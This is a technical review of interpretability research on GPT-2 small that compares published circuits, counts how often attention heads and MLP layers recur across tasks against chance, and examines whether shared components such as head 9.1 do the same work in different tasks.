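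Closing brackets is harder to classify. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models closed the right number of brackets in lines of code such as "print(str(501". GPT-2 small was always right when it needed one or two, but only 49% of the time for three and never for four. The paper then converted each head's output directly into logits. Twelve heads ranked the right number of brackets first in at least 70% of prompts: 1.1, 1.4, 2.6, 4.5, 5.3, 6.3, 7.6, 8.5, 9.10, 10.3, 10.5 and 11.8. Only 9.10 did so for more than one number of brackets.

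This method finds heads that write an answer but misses heads that supply those heads with information, and Rai and colleagues say they did not try to reconstruct a full circuit. As a comparison, they used activation patching, keeping every MLP and selecting heads separately at each token position. A single head at one position gave a faithfulness of 0.96 for one bracket and 0.91 for two, but three brackets required 1,264 combinations of head and position to reach 0.90. The 12 heads are therefore not comparable with the other lists, and the main count excludes them.

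In a hackathon report, Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues (2023) described a preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns. Saraipour and Zhang (2025) described one circuit for simple syllogisms and another for syllogisms about opposites. Khadka counts seven, five and nine named components in these three circuits but doesn't list them, so the inventory includes only their sizes. The recurrence counts below leave these circuits out and may therefore be somewhat low.

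The pronoun circuit in particular might add to the overlap. *Beyond Patching* reports that the heads that mattered for pronoun tasks also served agreement, greater-than or many tasks, and that none of its groups of heads was specific to pronoun tasks.

### Circuits that don't count

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) published a circuit for Python docstrings, in which the model has to name the next argument of a function. The circuit comes from a separate four-layer, attention-only model, although researchers often list it alongside the GPT-2 small circuits. Its head 3.0 is therefore unrelated to head 3.0 in GPT-2 small. Automated methods have since found subgraphs for the task in GPT-2 small, and one that Khadka found with ACDC had a faithfulness of 0.94. These subgraphs show which connections are enough for the task, but nobody has used them to work out what each head does, as Heimersheim and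 Janiak did for the smaller model.

The inventory also has no circuit for naming a country's capital. According to Khadka, no one has published a small one, and ACDC reached a faithfulness of only 0.72 at the thresholds he tried. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) compared three methods of locating the components behind gender bias in GPT-2 small, aiming to change the model's behaviour. The inventory leaves out their work and other purely automated searches because the resulting lists of components depend heavily on the method and threshold.

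### The inventory

The last two studies on the list are about ordered sequences. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) describes separate circuits for numerals, number words and months, which have 14, 19 and 13 heads respectively and 23 different heads in total. Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how the model names the day after a given day.

| Task | Example | Answer | Study | Parts named | Performance kept |
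|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 87% of logit difference |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or above | Hanna and colleagues | 7 heads, 4 MLPs | 89% of probability difference |
| Acronyms | The Chief Executive Officer ( | CEO | García-Carrasco and colleagues | 8 heads | slightly over 100% of logit difference |
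| Verb agreement | Alice | walks | Africa | 12 heads | 65% accuracy (full model 70%) |
| Multiple-choice bias | Answer Choices: (A) cat (B) dog Answer: ( | A | Li and Gao | 2 heads, 2 neurons in MLP 9 | partial list |
| Sequences | Ann born in March. Tom born in April. Eve born in | May | Lan and colleagues | 23 heads over three circuits, plus MLPs | 80–81% of logit difference |
| Next day | If today is Monday, tomorrow is | Tuesday | Gould and colleagues | 2 heads, 2 MLPs | all seven days right, with attention set by hand |
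| Closing brackets | print(str(501 | )) | Rai and colleagues | 12 heads | partial list |
| Gendered pronouns | So Dave is a really great friend, isn't | he | Mathwin and colleagues | 7 components | – |
| Simple syllogism | A is true and B matches A, so B is (paraphrased) | true | Saraipour and Zhang | 5 components | – |
| Opposite syllogism | Statement A and B are opposite. A is true. B is | false | Saraipour and Zhang | 9 components | – |

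The performance figures are not comparable across rows because the studies used different metrics and ablations. The IOI and acronym studies, for example, did not ablate the MLPs when measuring performance.

### Which heads recur?

The next table shows every head that appears in at least two of the seven lists. The three sequence circuits count as one list because they come from one study and use the same sentence templates. The letters N, W and M mark heads in the numeral, number-word and month circuits.

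| Head | IOI | Greater-than | Acronyms | Agreement | Multiple choice | Sequences | Next day | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | ✓ | | ✓ | | | W | | 3 |
| 8.11 | | ✓ | ✓ | | | W | | 3 |
| 9.1 | | ✓ | | | | N, W, M | ✓ | 3 |
| 0.1 | ✓ | | | | | N, W, M | | 2 |
| 1.0 | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| 2.2 | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | 2 |
| 4.11 | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | 2 |
| 5.5 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | 2 |
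| 6.9 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | 2 |
| 7.10 | | ✓ | | | | M | | 2 |
| 8.1 | | | | | ✓ | N, W | | 2 |
| 8.6 | ✓ | | | | | N, W | | 2 |
| 8.8 | | ✓ | | | | N, W, M | | 2 |
| 9.7 | ✓ | | | | | W | | 2 |
| 9.9 | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | 2 |
| 10.0 | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| 10.7 | ✓ | | | | | M | | 2 |
| 10.10 | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | 2 |
| 11.4 | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| Heads in this list only | 14 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
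| All heads in the list | 26 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 23 | 2 | 80 entries |

The 39 heads that appear once are:

| List | Heads found only there |
|---|---|
| IOI | 0.10, 3.0, 5.9, 7.3, 7.9, 8.10, 9.0, 9.6, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 11.2, 11.9, 11.10 |
| Greater-than | 5.1 |
| Agreement | 0.4, 0.8, 1.1, 2.1, 2.6, 6.0, 9.4, 11.6, 11.7 |
| Multiple choice | 10.8 |
| Sequences | 0.5, 1.5, 4.4, 4.10, 5.0, 6.1, 6.6, 6.10, 7.2, 7.6, 7.11, 8.9, 9.5 |
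| Next day | 10.3 |

Some recurrence would happen by chance. If someone drew seven lists of these sizes at random from the 144 heads, the chance that a given head would be in none of them is

118/144 × 137/144 × 136/144 × 132/144 × 142/144 × 121/144 × 142/144 = 0.55.

By the same method, an average of 13.8 heads would appear at least twice in random lists, compared with 19 in the real lists, and 1.5 would appear at least three times, compared with three. If each random list has as many heads in each layer as the real list it replaces, these averages rise to 14.4 and 1.8. The real lists overlap a little more than chance predicts, but random lists would produce three or more heads that appear at least three times about one time in five.

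The circuits overlap unevenly. All eight acronym heads appear in another list, five of them in IOI. A random head has a 42% chance of being in at least one of the other six lists, so eight random heads would all be shared in only about 1 in 1,100 draws. Greater-than and the sequence circuits share four heads, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1, compared with 1.1 expected by chance. The agreement circuit shares only three of its 12 heads with any other list, fewer than the five or so expected by chance. Agreement might use separate components, or the search might have picked some of the wrong heads.

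### How secure are the counts?

Of the three heads with the highest count, 5.8 has the weakest support. Wang and colleagues call it a "fuzzy" member of its class in IOI, it belongs to the weaker route in the acronym circuit, and removing it from the number-word circuit lowered performance by only 5%. Head 8.11 is the most important acronym head, but it is in only one of the three sequence circuits, where removing it lowered performance by 11%. Head 9.1 has the strongest support. It is one of the largest direct contributors in greater-than, one of the two next-day heads, and a member of all three sequence circuits, where removing it lowered performance by between 28% and 43%. However, all of these tasks involve items in a fixed order, so 9.1 recurs across a narrower range of tasks than its count might suggest.

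Other reasonable choices would change which heads make the top group:

- The extended greater-than circuit includes head 0.1, which would raise its count to three.
- Counting the three sequence circuits separately would raise 9.1 to five and give 12 heads a count of at least three. Five of those 12 would appear only in the sequence study.
- Including the bracket heads would raise 1.1, 2.6, 7.6 and 10.3 from one to two, but no further head would reach three.

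The result depends most on which version of the next-day circuit is used. Gould and colleagues got the right answer for every day from heads 9.1 and 10.3 and two MLPs, but only after cutting the usual path around those heads and forcing them to attend to the day. When they instead mean-ablated the other heads in the normal model, they also kept 8.1, 8.6 and 8.8, and for a stricter ablation they added 6.9. Each of these four extra heads is already in two lists, so using the six-head version would raise the number of heads that appear in three lists from three to seven. The number expected by chance is 1.9, or 2.4 with the layers matched. This would be fairly strong evidence that some heads recur more than chance predicts, but it would depend on how one study chose a few heads.

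A long enough list would make almost any head recur. Africa's agreement circuit has 125 heads, 87% of the model's total, and includes most heads in the other lists. It still leaves out 0.1, 2.2 and 5.8, which matter for other tasks.

### MLP layers

MLPs need a separate count because the searches for the IOI, agreement and bracket circuits covered only attention heads.

| Task | MLP layers that matter | Evidence |
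|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 8, 9, 10, 11 | path patching; the extended circuit adds 0 to 3 |
| Sequences | 0, 8, 9, 10 | removing any one costs over 20% in all three tasks |
| Next day | 0, 9 | both are in the smallest working circuit |
| Multiple choice | 9 | two neurons |
| IOI | 0 | removing any other single layer has little effect |
| Acronyms | none | activation patching |

MLP 9 appears in four of these six rows, more often than any head appears in the seven head lists. Lan and colleagues found that removing it from the full model cut performance by 71% on numerals and 84% on number words and months. Because there are only 12 MLP layers, circuits are much more likely to share a layer than a head. Even so, if the four studies that name MLP 9 had each picked the same number of layers at random, the chance that any one layer would be in all four is about 2%. Three of the four tasks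 involve ordered items, as with head 9.1, but the multiple-choice bias fits that pattern less obviously.

MLP 0 also appears in four rows if greater-than includes the extended circuit. The main exception is the acronym study, in which García-Carrasco and colleagues patched the MLPs and found none that mattered. They had expected this because the task mostly requires moving information between token positions.

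### Does an automated search find the same components?

Khadka provides a partial check on the published lists. He used reinforcement learning to train a program that prunes GPT-2 small's graph, starting with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest and removing them in batches. The training reward favors smaller circuits but includes a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained the program on variants of IOI, greater-than and the docstring task, then froze it and applied it to tasks it hadn't seen.

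For the six new tasks with published components, the resulting circuits contained 42 of the 44:

| Task | Named components recovered |
|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 7 of 7 |
| Verb agreement | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogism | 5 of 5 |
| Opposite syllogism | 9 of 9 |
| Multiple choice | 3 of 3 |

Khadka takes this as evidence that the program found the real mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that the published lists are right, because the circuits are large enough to contain most components anyway. Even the smallest circuit, for verb agreement, has 480 edges. A typical head is at one end of about 420 of the model's 32,491 edges, so 480 edges drawn at random would miss it only about 0.2% of the time. Edges in a real circuit cluster around fewer components than random edges would, but Khadka doesn't report how many components the circuits contain, so it is hard to say how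 strong a result 42 of 44 is. He did show that random circuits of the same size are unfaithful, which tests whether the particular edges matter but not whether the named heads do.

Khadka's example prompt for agreement is "The author near the cars", which the model should continue with "is", whereas Africa's base task uses a single name followed by an ordinary verb. Recovering 11 of Africa's 12 heads on a different kind of sentence could mean that those heads handle agreement in general, or that the circuit is big enough to include nearly any head. Smaller circuits would make a better test. ACDC needed only 67 edges for pronouns and 103 for acronyms at a faithfulness of 0.94, so if the named heads appeared in those circuits, size would be a less likely explanation.

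## Does a shared head do the same work in different tasks?

Head 9.1 helps GPT-2 small predict the day after Monday and predict an end year later than 1732 for a war that began in 1732. The recurrence counts show that the head matters in both tasks, but they don't show that it computes the same thing in both.

Researchers can compare a head's work in two tasks by looking at where it attends, what it writes and which later components read the result. The tasks can match on one of these and differ on another, as IOI and greater-than do for head 5.5. The strongest evidence that a head does the same work in both tasks comes from setting it by hand in one task and correctly predicting the effect on later heads from what researchers learned in the other.

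### A repair carried from one task to another

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, which is also the source of the most cited figure for reuse, a 78% overlap between two circuits. They measured this overlap in GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 24 layers and 384 heads, because GPT-2 small does poorly on the second of their two tasks. Head numbers in GPT-2 medium do not correspond to those in GPT-2 small.

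For the first task, IOI, path patching on 1,000 sentences identified the same classes of heads in GPT-2 medium that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. However, the negative name mover in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of that name. It therefore helps the right answer, while the negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against it.

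The second task was Colored Objects. A prompt gives a worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy. In IOI, the inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, "John". In Colored Objects, the repeated word is the object in the question. What Merullo and colleagues call content gatherer heads pass it to the mover heads, which use it to find the word to copy. When the researchers stopped three content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at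 49.9%.

The two circuits share 25 heads. IOI has four others (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and Colored Objects has three others, all content gatherers. The 78% is therefore the Jaccard overlap, 25/32. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads out of 384 would share about two.

This high overlap is not an estimate of how much two tasks usually share, because Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects for its apparent need for the same strategy as IOI. They also counted only the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search, and they say there is no exact way to measure overlap. The overlap was far lower for less similar tasks in the same model. Their greater-than circuit has nine heads, three of which are also in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. The Jaccard overlaps are 0.09 and 0.12, close to the 0.06 between IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small.

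The repair changed the four IOI heads missing from the Colored Objects circuit. The three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) were active on the colour prompts, but they attended to the right colour as well as the wrong ones, and patching them slightly improved the answers. The negative mover mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is idle. Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

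| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The adjustment introduced no new mistakes. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and any head that does this will improve the score if it is made to attend to the wrong answers.

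The inhibition heads provide a better test, because in IOI they work mainly by changing where the mover heads attend. If they do the same with colours, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong ones. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. So the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works on colours as well as names, even though the unmodified model gets no benefit from it on the colour task. Comparing the two circuits' lists of components would count these heads as a difference.

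In the larger GPT-2 XL, the overlap between two tasks' most important heads is an even poorer guide to whether heads do the same work in both. None of the ten heads that most affected the output in IOI was among the top ten for Colored Objects, yet four of them still acted as mover heads on that task, and a fifth acted as a negative mover. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a bigger model has more ways to reach the same result, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads.

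### What the IOI heads write in GPT-2 small

*Talking Heads*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports a similar result in GPT-2 small for how the S-inhibition heads affect name mover 9.9. On 200 IOI prompts, half with each name order, the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of one fixed direction taken from its weights. Scaling this direction one way made 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, whatever the names were. At least part of 8.10's output is therefore closer to a signal to avoid the item in a given position than a signal to avoid a particular name.

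A signal like that could be useful for any list. The researchers also tested the model on recalling an item from a longer list, which it does less reliably as the list grows. Adjusting the mechanism they had found in IOI often raised accuracy by more than 20%. This is the closest result in GPT-2 small to the GPT-2 medium repair. Both tasks, like Colored Objects, involve choosing one item from several in the prompt.

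*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* examines an earlier step in IOI, the position signal from the induction heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and people can often describe what activates it. In layer 5, three features mattered for IOI, and all three seemed to mark a repeated word that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

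If that reading is right, the signal should still work after almost any change that keeps the repeated name on the same side of "and". The researchers replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6 with the output from prompts that had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against a baseline with those outputs set to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. These results count against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the signal encodes the distance between the two mentions.

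The result also helps with the open question about head 5.5, which copies the next token in the greater-than task but supplies a position in the IOI task. The features suggest that the output of layer 5 contains information about the earlier copy's position, separate from the token that followed it. Three of the IOI induction heads are in layer 5, so the result doesn't show how much of this information comes from 5.5.

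### Numerals, number words and months

The most detailed comparison of functions within GPT-2 small is the sequence study by Lan and colleagues, which covers circuits for numerals, number words and months. Each prompt places three or four items from a sequence among other words, as in "Kyle born in February. Bob born in March." The corrupted prompts replace the items with random ones of the same type. Eight heads belong to all three circuits. Four of them (0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1) each lower performance by more than 20% when removed from any of the circuits. The Jaccard overlap between the heads in the numeral and number-word circuits is 13/20, or 0.65. The months circuit overlaps less with both, at 0.42 for numerals and 0.45 for number words.

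Lan and colleagues propose that the main parts work in order:

- **0.1** responds to repeated words. It probably has no special connection with sequences and matters here because every prompt repeats a phrase such as "born in".
- **1.5** links items of the same type, whether or not they are in order. It belongs only to the numeral and number-word circuits.
- **4.4** links items only when they are in order. In a prompt with months in order and numerals shuffled, the months attended to earlier months but the numerals did not attend to earlier numerals.
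- **7.11** brings information about the items to the end of the prompt, with more weight on the recent ones.
- **9.1** attends to the latest item and promotes the next.
- **MLP 9** produces most of the final switch from the latest item to the next one.

The evidence for MLP 9 comes partly from applying the logit lens after each layer. The top prediction is usually the latest item in the prompt after layer 8, then changes to the next item in the sequence after layer 9. This happened in 99.7% of numeral prompts, 97% of month prompts and 91% of number-word prompts. Head 9.1 acts in the same layer, just before the MLP, so this method can't fully separate their effects.

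Removing the parts one at a time shows their relative importance more clearly. The next table gives the percentage of performance lost when Lan and colleagues removed each part, first from the circuit and then from the otherwise intact model.

| Part | Numerals: circuit / model | Number words: circuit / model | Months: circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 / 5 | 79 / 92 | 52 / 30 |
| 1.5 | 28 / 14 | 19 / 38 | – / 13 |
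| 4.4 | 33 / 13 | 34 / 52 | 73 / 54 |
| 7.11 | 42 / 47 | 45 / 62 | 45 / 47 |
| 9.1 | 35 / 9 | 28 / 30 | 43 / 44 |
| MLP 9 | – / 71 | – / 84 | – / 84 |

Only head 7.11 and MLP 9 are of similar importance in all three tasks. Removing head 0.1 from the full model barely affects performance on numerals but nearly destroys it on number words. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model has backup routes for numerals, which would also explain why removing head 9.1 lowers performance by 35% within the circuit but only 9% in the full model.

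They also ran each circuit on the other tasks, with everything outside that circuit ablated. The scores below are percentages of the full model's logit difference.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81 | 48 | 114 |
| Number words | 87 | 81 | 104 |
| Months | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| IOI | −7 | −16 | −9 |

The numeral circuit handles months better than the full model, so the months task apparently needs little beyond what this circuit supplies. The month circuit does badly on numerals because it lacks something that task needs. The IOI circuit fails on all three tasks even though this version includes every MLP layer, so including MLP 9 is not enough to perform them.

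The design of the prompts probably raises the overlap. All three tasks use the same sentences with only the sequence items changed, so one numeral prompt describes ham as "bought in 2". Any head that processes the repeated sentence pattern would be useful in all three circuits, even if it did nothing specific to ordered items. This is the most likely reason head 0.1 is shared, and it may partly explain why 7.11 is too. Lan and colleagues think 7.11 could be detecting where the next item belongs in the pattern. Heads 4.4 and 9.1 are better candidates for a shared function specific to ordered items.

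### One description for head 9.1?

Head 9.1 is the best case to examine because several groups have studied it on different tasks. It belongs to five circuits if we count the three sequence tasks separately.

| Task | Where 9.1 attends | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | latest number | after "78": 79, 80, 81 |
| Number words | latest number word | after "six": seventh, eighth, seven |
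| Months | latest month | after "August": eighth, ninth |
| Next day | partly the day, mostly the first token | the next day, with some irrelevant tokens |
| Greater-than | last two digits of the start year | the start year, according to Hanna and colleagues |

The first three rows come from a test of the head's weights. Lan and colleagues passed single tokens through 9.1's output-value part and checked whether the next item was among the top five results. The next number was among them for 87% of the numbers from 1 to 97, compared with an average of 3% across all heads.

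The next-day study by Gould and colleagues provides independent evidence, since its prompts contain one day and no sequence to continue. Head 9.1 was the only head whose direct output ranked the right day above the other six in every prompt, although it gave the day only 21% of its attention on average. Weakening the signal for the word "tomorrow" before layer 9 reduced this attention, and strengthening the signal increased it. Context therefore affects how much 9.1 reads from the day, while its weights determine what it does with what it reads. The study also tested numbers from 1 to 100 in a simplified setup that fixed 9.1's attention on the number and left out the other head and late MLP that the day task needed. This setup gave the right successor 83 times.

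Lan and colleagues report that head 9.1 doesn't output months at all, but the next-day study found that it ranked the right month above all the others in 11 of 12 prompts. Both can be true, because Lan and colleagues compared months with the whole vocabulary, while the next-day study compared them only with each other. After "August", 9.1 could promote "September" above every other month but promote "ninth" even more. If so, it writes something like "the next rank", and later components have to turn that into a month.

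Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads of this kind in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. They define a successor head as one that passes a weights test like Lan and colleagues' on more than half of a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens. These heads also favour all later items, not just the next one, over earlier items. The paper calls this a greater-than bias.

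This bias could explain 9.1's place in the greater-than circuit, where any later year is correct. Hanna and colleagues described their seven heads as a group that copies the start year, but the weights test suggests that 9.1 would also promote the numbers just above it. This would fit with 9.1 being the only one of the seven that makes a large direct contribution to the logits. MLP 9 reads 9.1's output in the greater-than circuit, and in the next-day circuit MLP 9 lowers the logit of the day already mentioned.

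In all five circuits, then, 9.1 can be described fairly well as reading an item from an ordered series and promoting the items that follow. The description fits months least well, because most of what 9.1 promotes there isn't a month. It still needs a transfer test. If it is right, replacing 9.1's output in a month prompt with its output from a numeral prompt should shift the predicted month accordingly.

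Experiments on a different model, Pythia-1.4B, come close to testing this. Gould and colleagues found features in its first MLP layer that track the last digit of an item's position in its series, so "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. They swapped these features and checked whether the successor head's output changed to match. When the new digit was higher, the output matched it in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. The method failed for days and letters. The head seems to read a signal common to several series, but that signal doesn't account for everything the head does.

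On a random sample of text, the same Pythia head also helped the model predict acronyms, which has no obvious connection with counting. This exact combination may not occur in GPT-2 small, where head 9.1 isn't among the eight acronym heads. But tests made up entirely of ordered series could not have revealed such a second role.

### How many heads have only one role?

Finding a head's other roles requires studying it on ordinary text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* did this for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

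The researchers trained one autoencoder on each layer's combined attention output. Each feature's direction divides into 12 slices, one per head, and a slice's relative length indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. For each head, they took the ten features with the largest share from that head and read examples of text that activated them. If all ten seemed related, the head was a candidate for having a single role.

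| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related apart from one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% refers to the 130 heads outside the first row. The paper treats it as a lower bound because one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has more than one role, but a head with ten related features could still have another role further down its list.

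That second step is open to doubt. Researchers could interpret only about 80% of a random sample of the features, and a feature that nobody can interpret won't fit into any group. If each of a head's ten features had an independent 80% chance of being interpretable, all ten would be interpretable in only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of heads. The estimate could therefore have been near 90% even if every head had a single role. A head's top features may be easier to interpret than random ones, which would weaken this objection, but a few uninterpretable features can still change the strict count substantially.

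The result also depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 promote words that suit the topic of the text. The head counted as polysemantic because some topics were unrelated, although the paper notes that it could equally be a general "context" head.

The researchers checked one head, 10.2, without using the autoencoders. Its features suggested that it copied digits from earlier in the text and also completed web addresses. They made a test set for each task and ablated the layer 10 heads one at a time. Ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both sets. This is good evidence that 10.2 has both roles, but they reported no equivalent test for the other 129 heads.

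### Are the recurring heads different?

Heads that recur across circuits appear more often than expected among the candidates for a single role. The paper marks 11 of its 14 candidates in a table of notable heads: 1.5, 2.9, 3.2, 4.11, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10, 8.1, 9.0, 9.9 and 10.10. Six of these (4.11, 6.9, 7.10, 8.1, 9.9 and 10.10) are among the 19 heads that appear in at least two published lists. A random set of 19 heads would contain 1.5 of the 11 on average, and would contain six or more about once in 1,400 draws.

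Most of the six heads perform a simple operation that many tasks could use. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token, 6.9 and 7.10 are induction heads, and 9.9 and 10.10 copy names and capital letters. This makes it more plausible that they do the same work wherever they recur. The comparison may also be somewhat biased, because roles like induction are easy to recognise both when reading features and when tracing a circuit.

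One description might cover head 10.7's role in both of its circuits, although the head isn't one of the marked candidates. Its features lower the logits of words that have already appeared. In IOI, this would hurt performance by lowering the logit of "Mary", the right answer. In the months task, it would help, because the score is the logit of the next month minus that of the latest month in the prompt.

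Wang et al. and Lan et al. both describe head 0.1 as a duplicate-token head, but its six strongest features all respond to the word "of". The features suggest that head 0.5 is the one that detects duplicates in layer 0. Either duplicate detection is a minor role for 0.1, or its top ten features don't represent the head well.

Whether head 8.1 has a single role depends on how broadly that role is described. All ten of its features involve copying prepositions such as "with" and "from", so it counts as a candidate for a single role. However, it also promotes the day already mentioned in the next-day task and attends to the letter "A" in multiple-choice questions. "Copies prepositions" fits neither of these tasks. A description broad enough to fit both, such as "copies something from earlier in the text", would also fit many other heads.

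Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a way to look for separate roles without first choosing a description. HeadVis is a tool from Anthropic for examining what a head does across a broad sample of text. They used it on an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's commercial models, which earlier work had studied only for its part in tracking the width of a line. On ordinary text, it did three things:

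- In a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", it attended from the second piece to the first.
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attended from "ability" to "interpret".
- At the end of a line, it attended to the previous line break, which was the behaviour already known.

Luger and colleagues then plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it had the most effect. In all three plots, the points formed separate clusters that matched the three behaviours. These clusters and the attention patterns together made the researchers fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, although a difference that shows up clearly in a plot may have no effect on the head's attention.

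A second head gave the opposite result. None of the text that activated it most contained multiple-choice questions, although earlier work had identified it as the head that selects the answers to them. In that text, it picked out and copied whatever the model had marked as relevant, such as the person about to speak in a dialogue. The points formed one continuous cloud. Features for different kinds of relevant content were almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general role, although they don't have a description precise enough to test on new examples.

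Head 8.1 would be a good subject for the same analysis. If its activity on prepositions, days and answer letters formed one cluster, "copying" would be a reasonable description of a single role. Separate clusters would suggest that what the head does in different circuits has less in common than the shared label implies.

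## Are the shared parts special to related tasks, or needed by almost any task?

GPT-2 small fails at IOI without MLP 0, and it uses head 9.1 for both years and weekdays. Both components recur across tasks, but probably for different reasons that a recurrence count doesn't capture. MLP 0 seems to prepare tokens for whatever the later layers do with them, so almost any task may need it. Head 9.1 handles items that come in a fixed order, which most tasks don't involve.

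### Telling the two apart

One way to tell whether shared parts are special to related tasks is to ablate the circuit for task B and measure performance on task A. If performance falls as much as it does when A's own circuit is ablated, A's circuit isn't specific to A. The test also needs an unrelated task, C. If A and B share an algorithm, removing the shared parts should lower performance on both but not on C. If the parts are general, performance on C should fall too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, summarise this test as a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average it loses without each of the other tasks' circuits. A task that loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 55 without each of the others has a gap of 5.

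A second test runs task A on B's circuit alone. It measures faithfulness as usual, with clean and corrupted prompts from task A, but keeps the edges in B's circuit instead of A's. This shows whether B's parts are enough for A. Large circuits have an advantage because they may contain A's parts by chance.

Both tests need a comparison with random sets of the same size, because removing any part of a model does some damage. Li and Subramani draw their random sets from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which tests the IOI and greater-than circuits among others, builds random circuits from random input-to-output paths, so that every part is connected.

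Random sets of heads are a weak control, because most heads do very little on any one task. A set of general-purpose parts would outperform them on every task. Another task's circuit is a stricter control, because its parts are known to matter for at least one task.

### Nine early heads that help on every task

*Beyond Patching* sorts the parts of GPT-2 small by how many of 12 tasks use them. The tasks are IOI, Colored Objects, two versions of greater-than (years and prices), three of subject-verb agreement, two about countries, and three about gender or professions. The method, spectral circuit analysis (SCA), divides the model into 168 units: the 144 heads, and two weight matrices from each MLP layer. It represents each head by its output-value weights only. It works as follows:

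1. Take 100 prompts per task, with five paraphrases of each. Compute how a small change in every weight would change the loss on the task, and average this gradient over the paraphrases.
2. Within each layer, treating heads and MLPs separately, find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size.
3. Score each unit by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way from prompt to prompt.
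4. For each pair of tasks, measure how far the unit's two sets of directions overlap, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (one set contains the other). Multiply this by the geometric mean of the unit's importance in the two tasks.

The last step stops a unit from counting as shared when it matters to only one of the tasks. With an overlap of 0.8, a unit with an importance of 0.5 on both tasks gets 0.4, while one with 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on the other gets 0.24.

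Clustering the tasks by similarity gave families for number comparison, agreement, factual recall and gender, with IOI and Colored Objects on their own. A unit is universal if its weighted overlap is high across all pairs of tasks. If it isn't universal, it belongs to a family if its overlap is high among that family's tasks and clearly higher than in any other family. Of the remaining units, those dominated by one task are task-specific and the rest are mixed.

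SCA labelled nine heads universal: 0.1, 0.9, 1.6, 1.7, 1.10, 1.11, 2.1, 2.7 and 2.9. To check them, the researchers restricted the residual stream to the directions belonging to these heads, measured the change in logit difference, called the lift, and compared it with the lift from random groups of nine units. The lift from the universal heads was positive on all 12 tasks, ranging from 0.86 to 4.51, and was always at least 2.8 standard deviations from the random average.

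This is good evidence that the nine heads carry something useful for every task, but weaker evidence that every task needs them. The researchers describe the test as ablation, but it keeps a group's directions, which makes it closer to a test of sufficiency. Removing the nine heads from an otherwise normal model would test necessity more directly.

Of the nine heads that SCA finds most general, only 0.1 and 2.1 appear in any of the seven circuit lists behind the recurrence counts. Those lists name 58 of the model's 144 heads, and nine random heads from the same layers would include 2.6 listed heads on average. So these heads are no more likely than others in their layers to appear in a published circuit.

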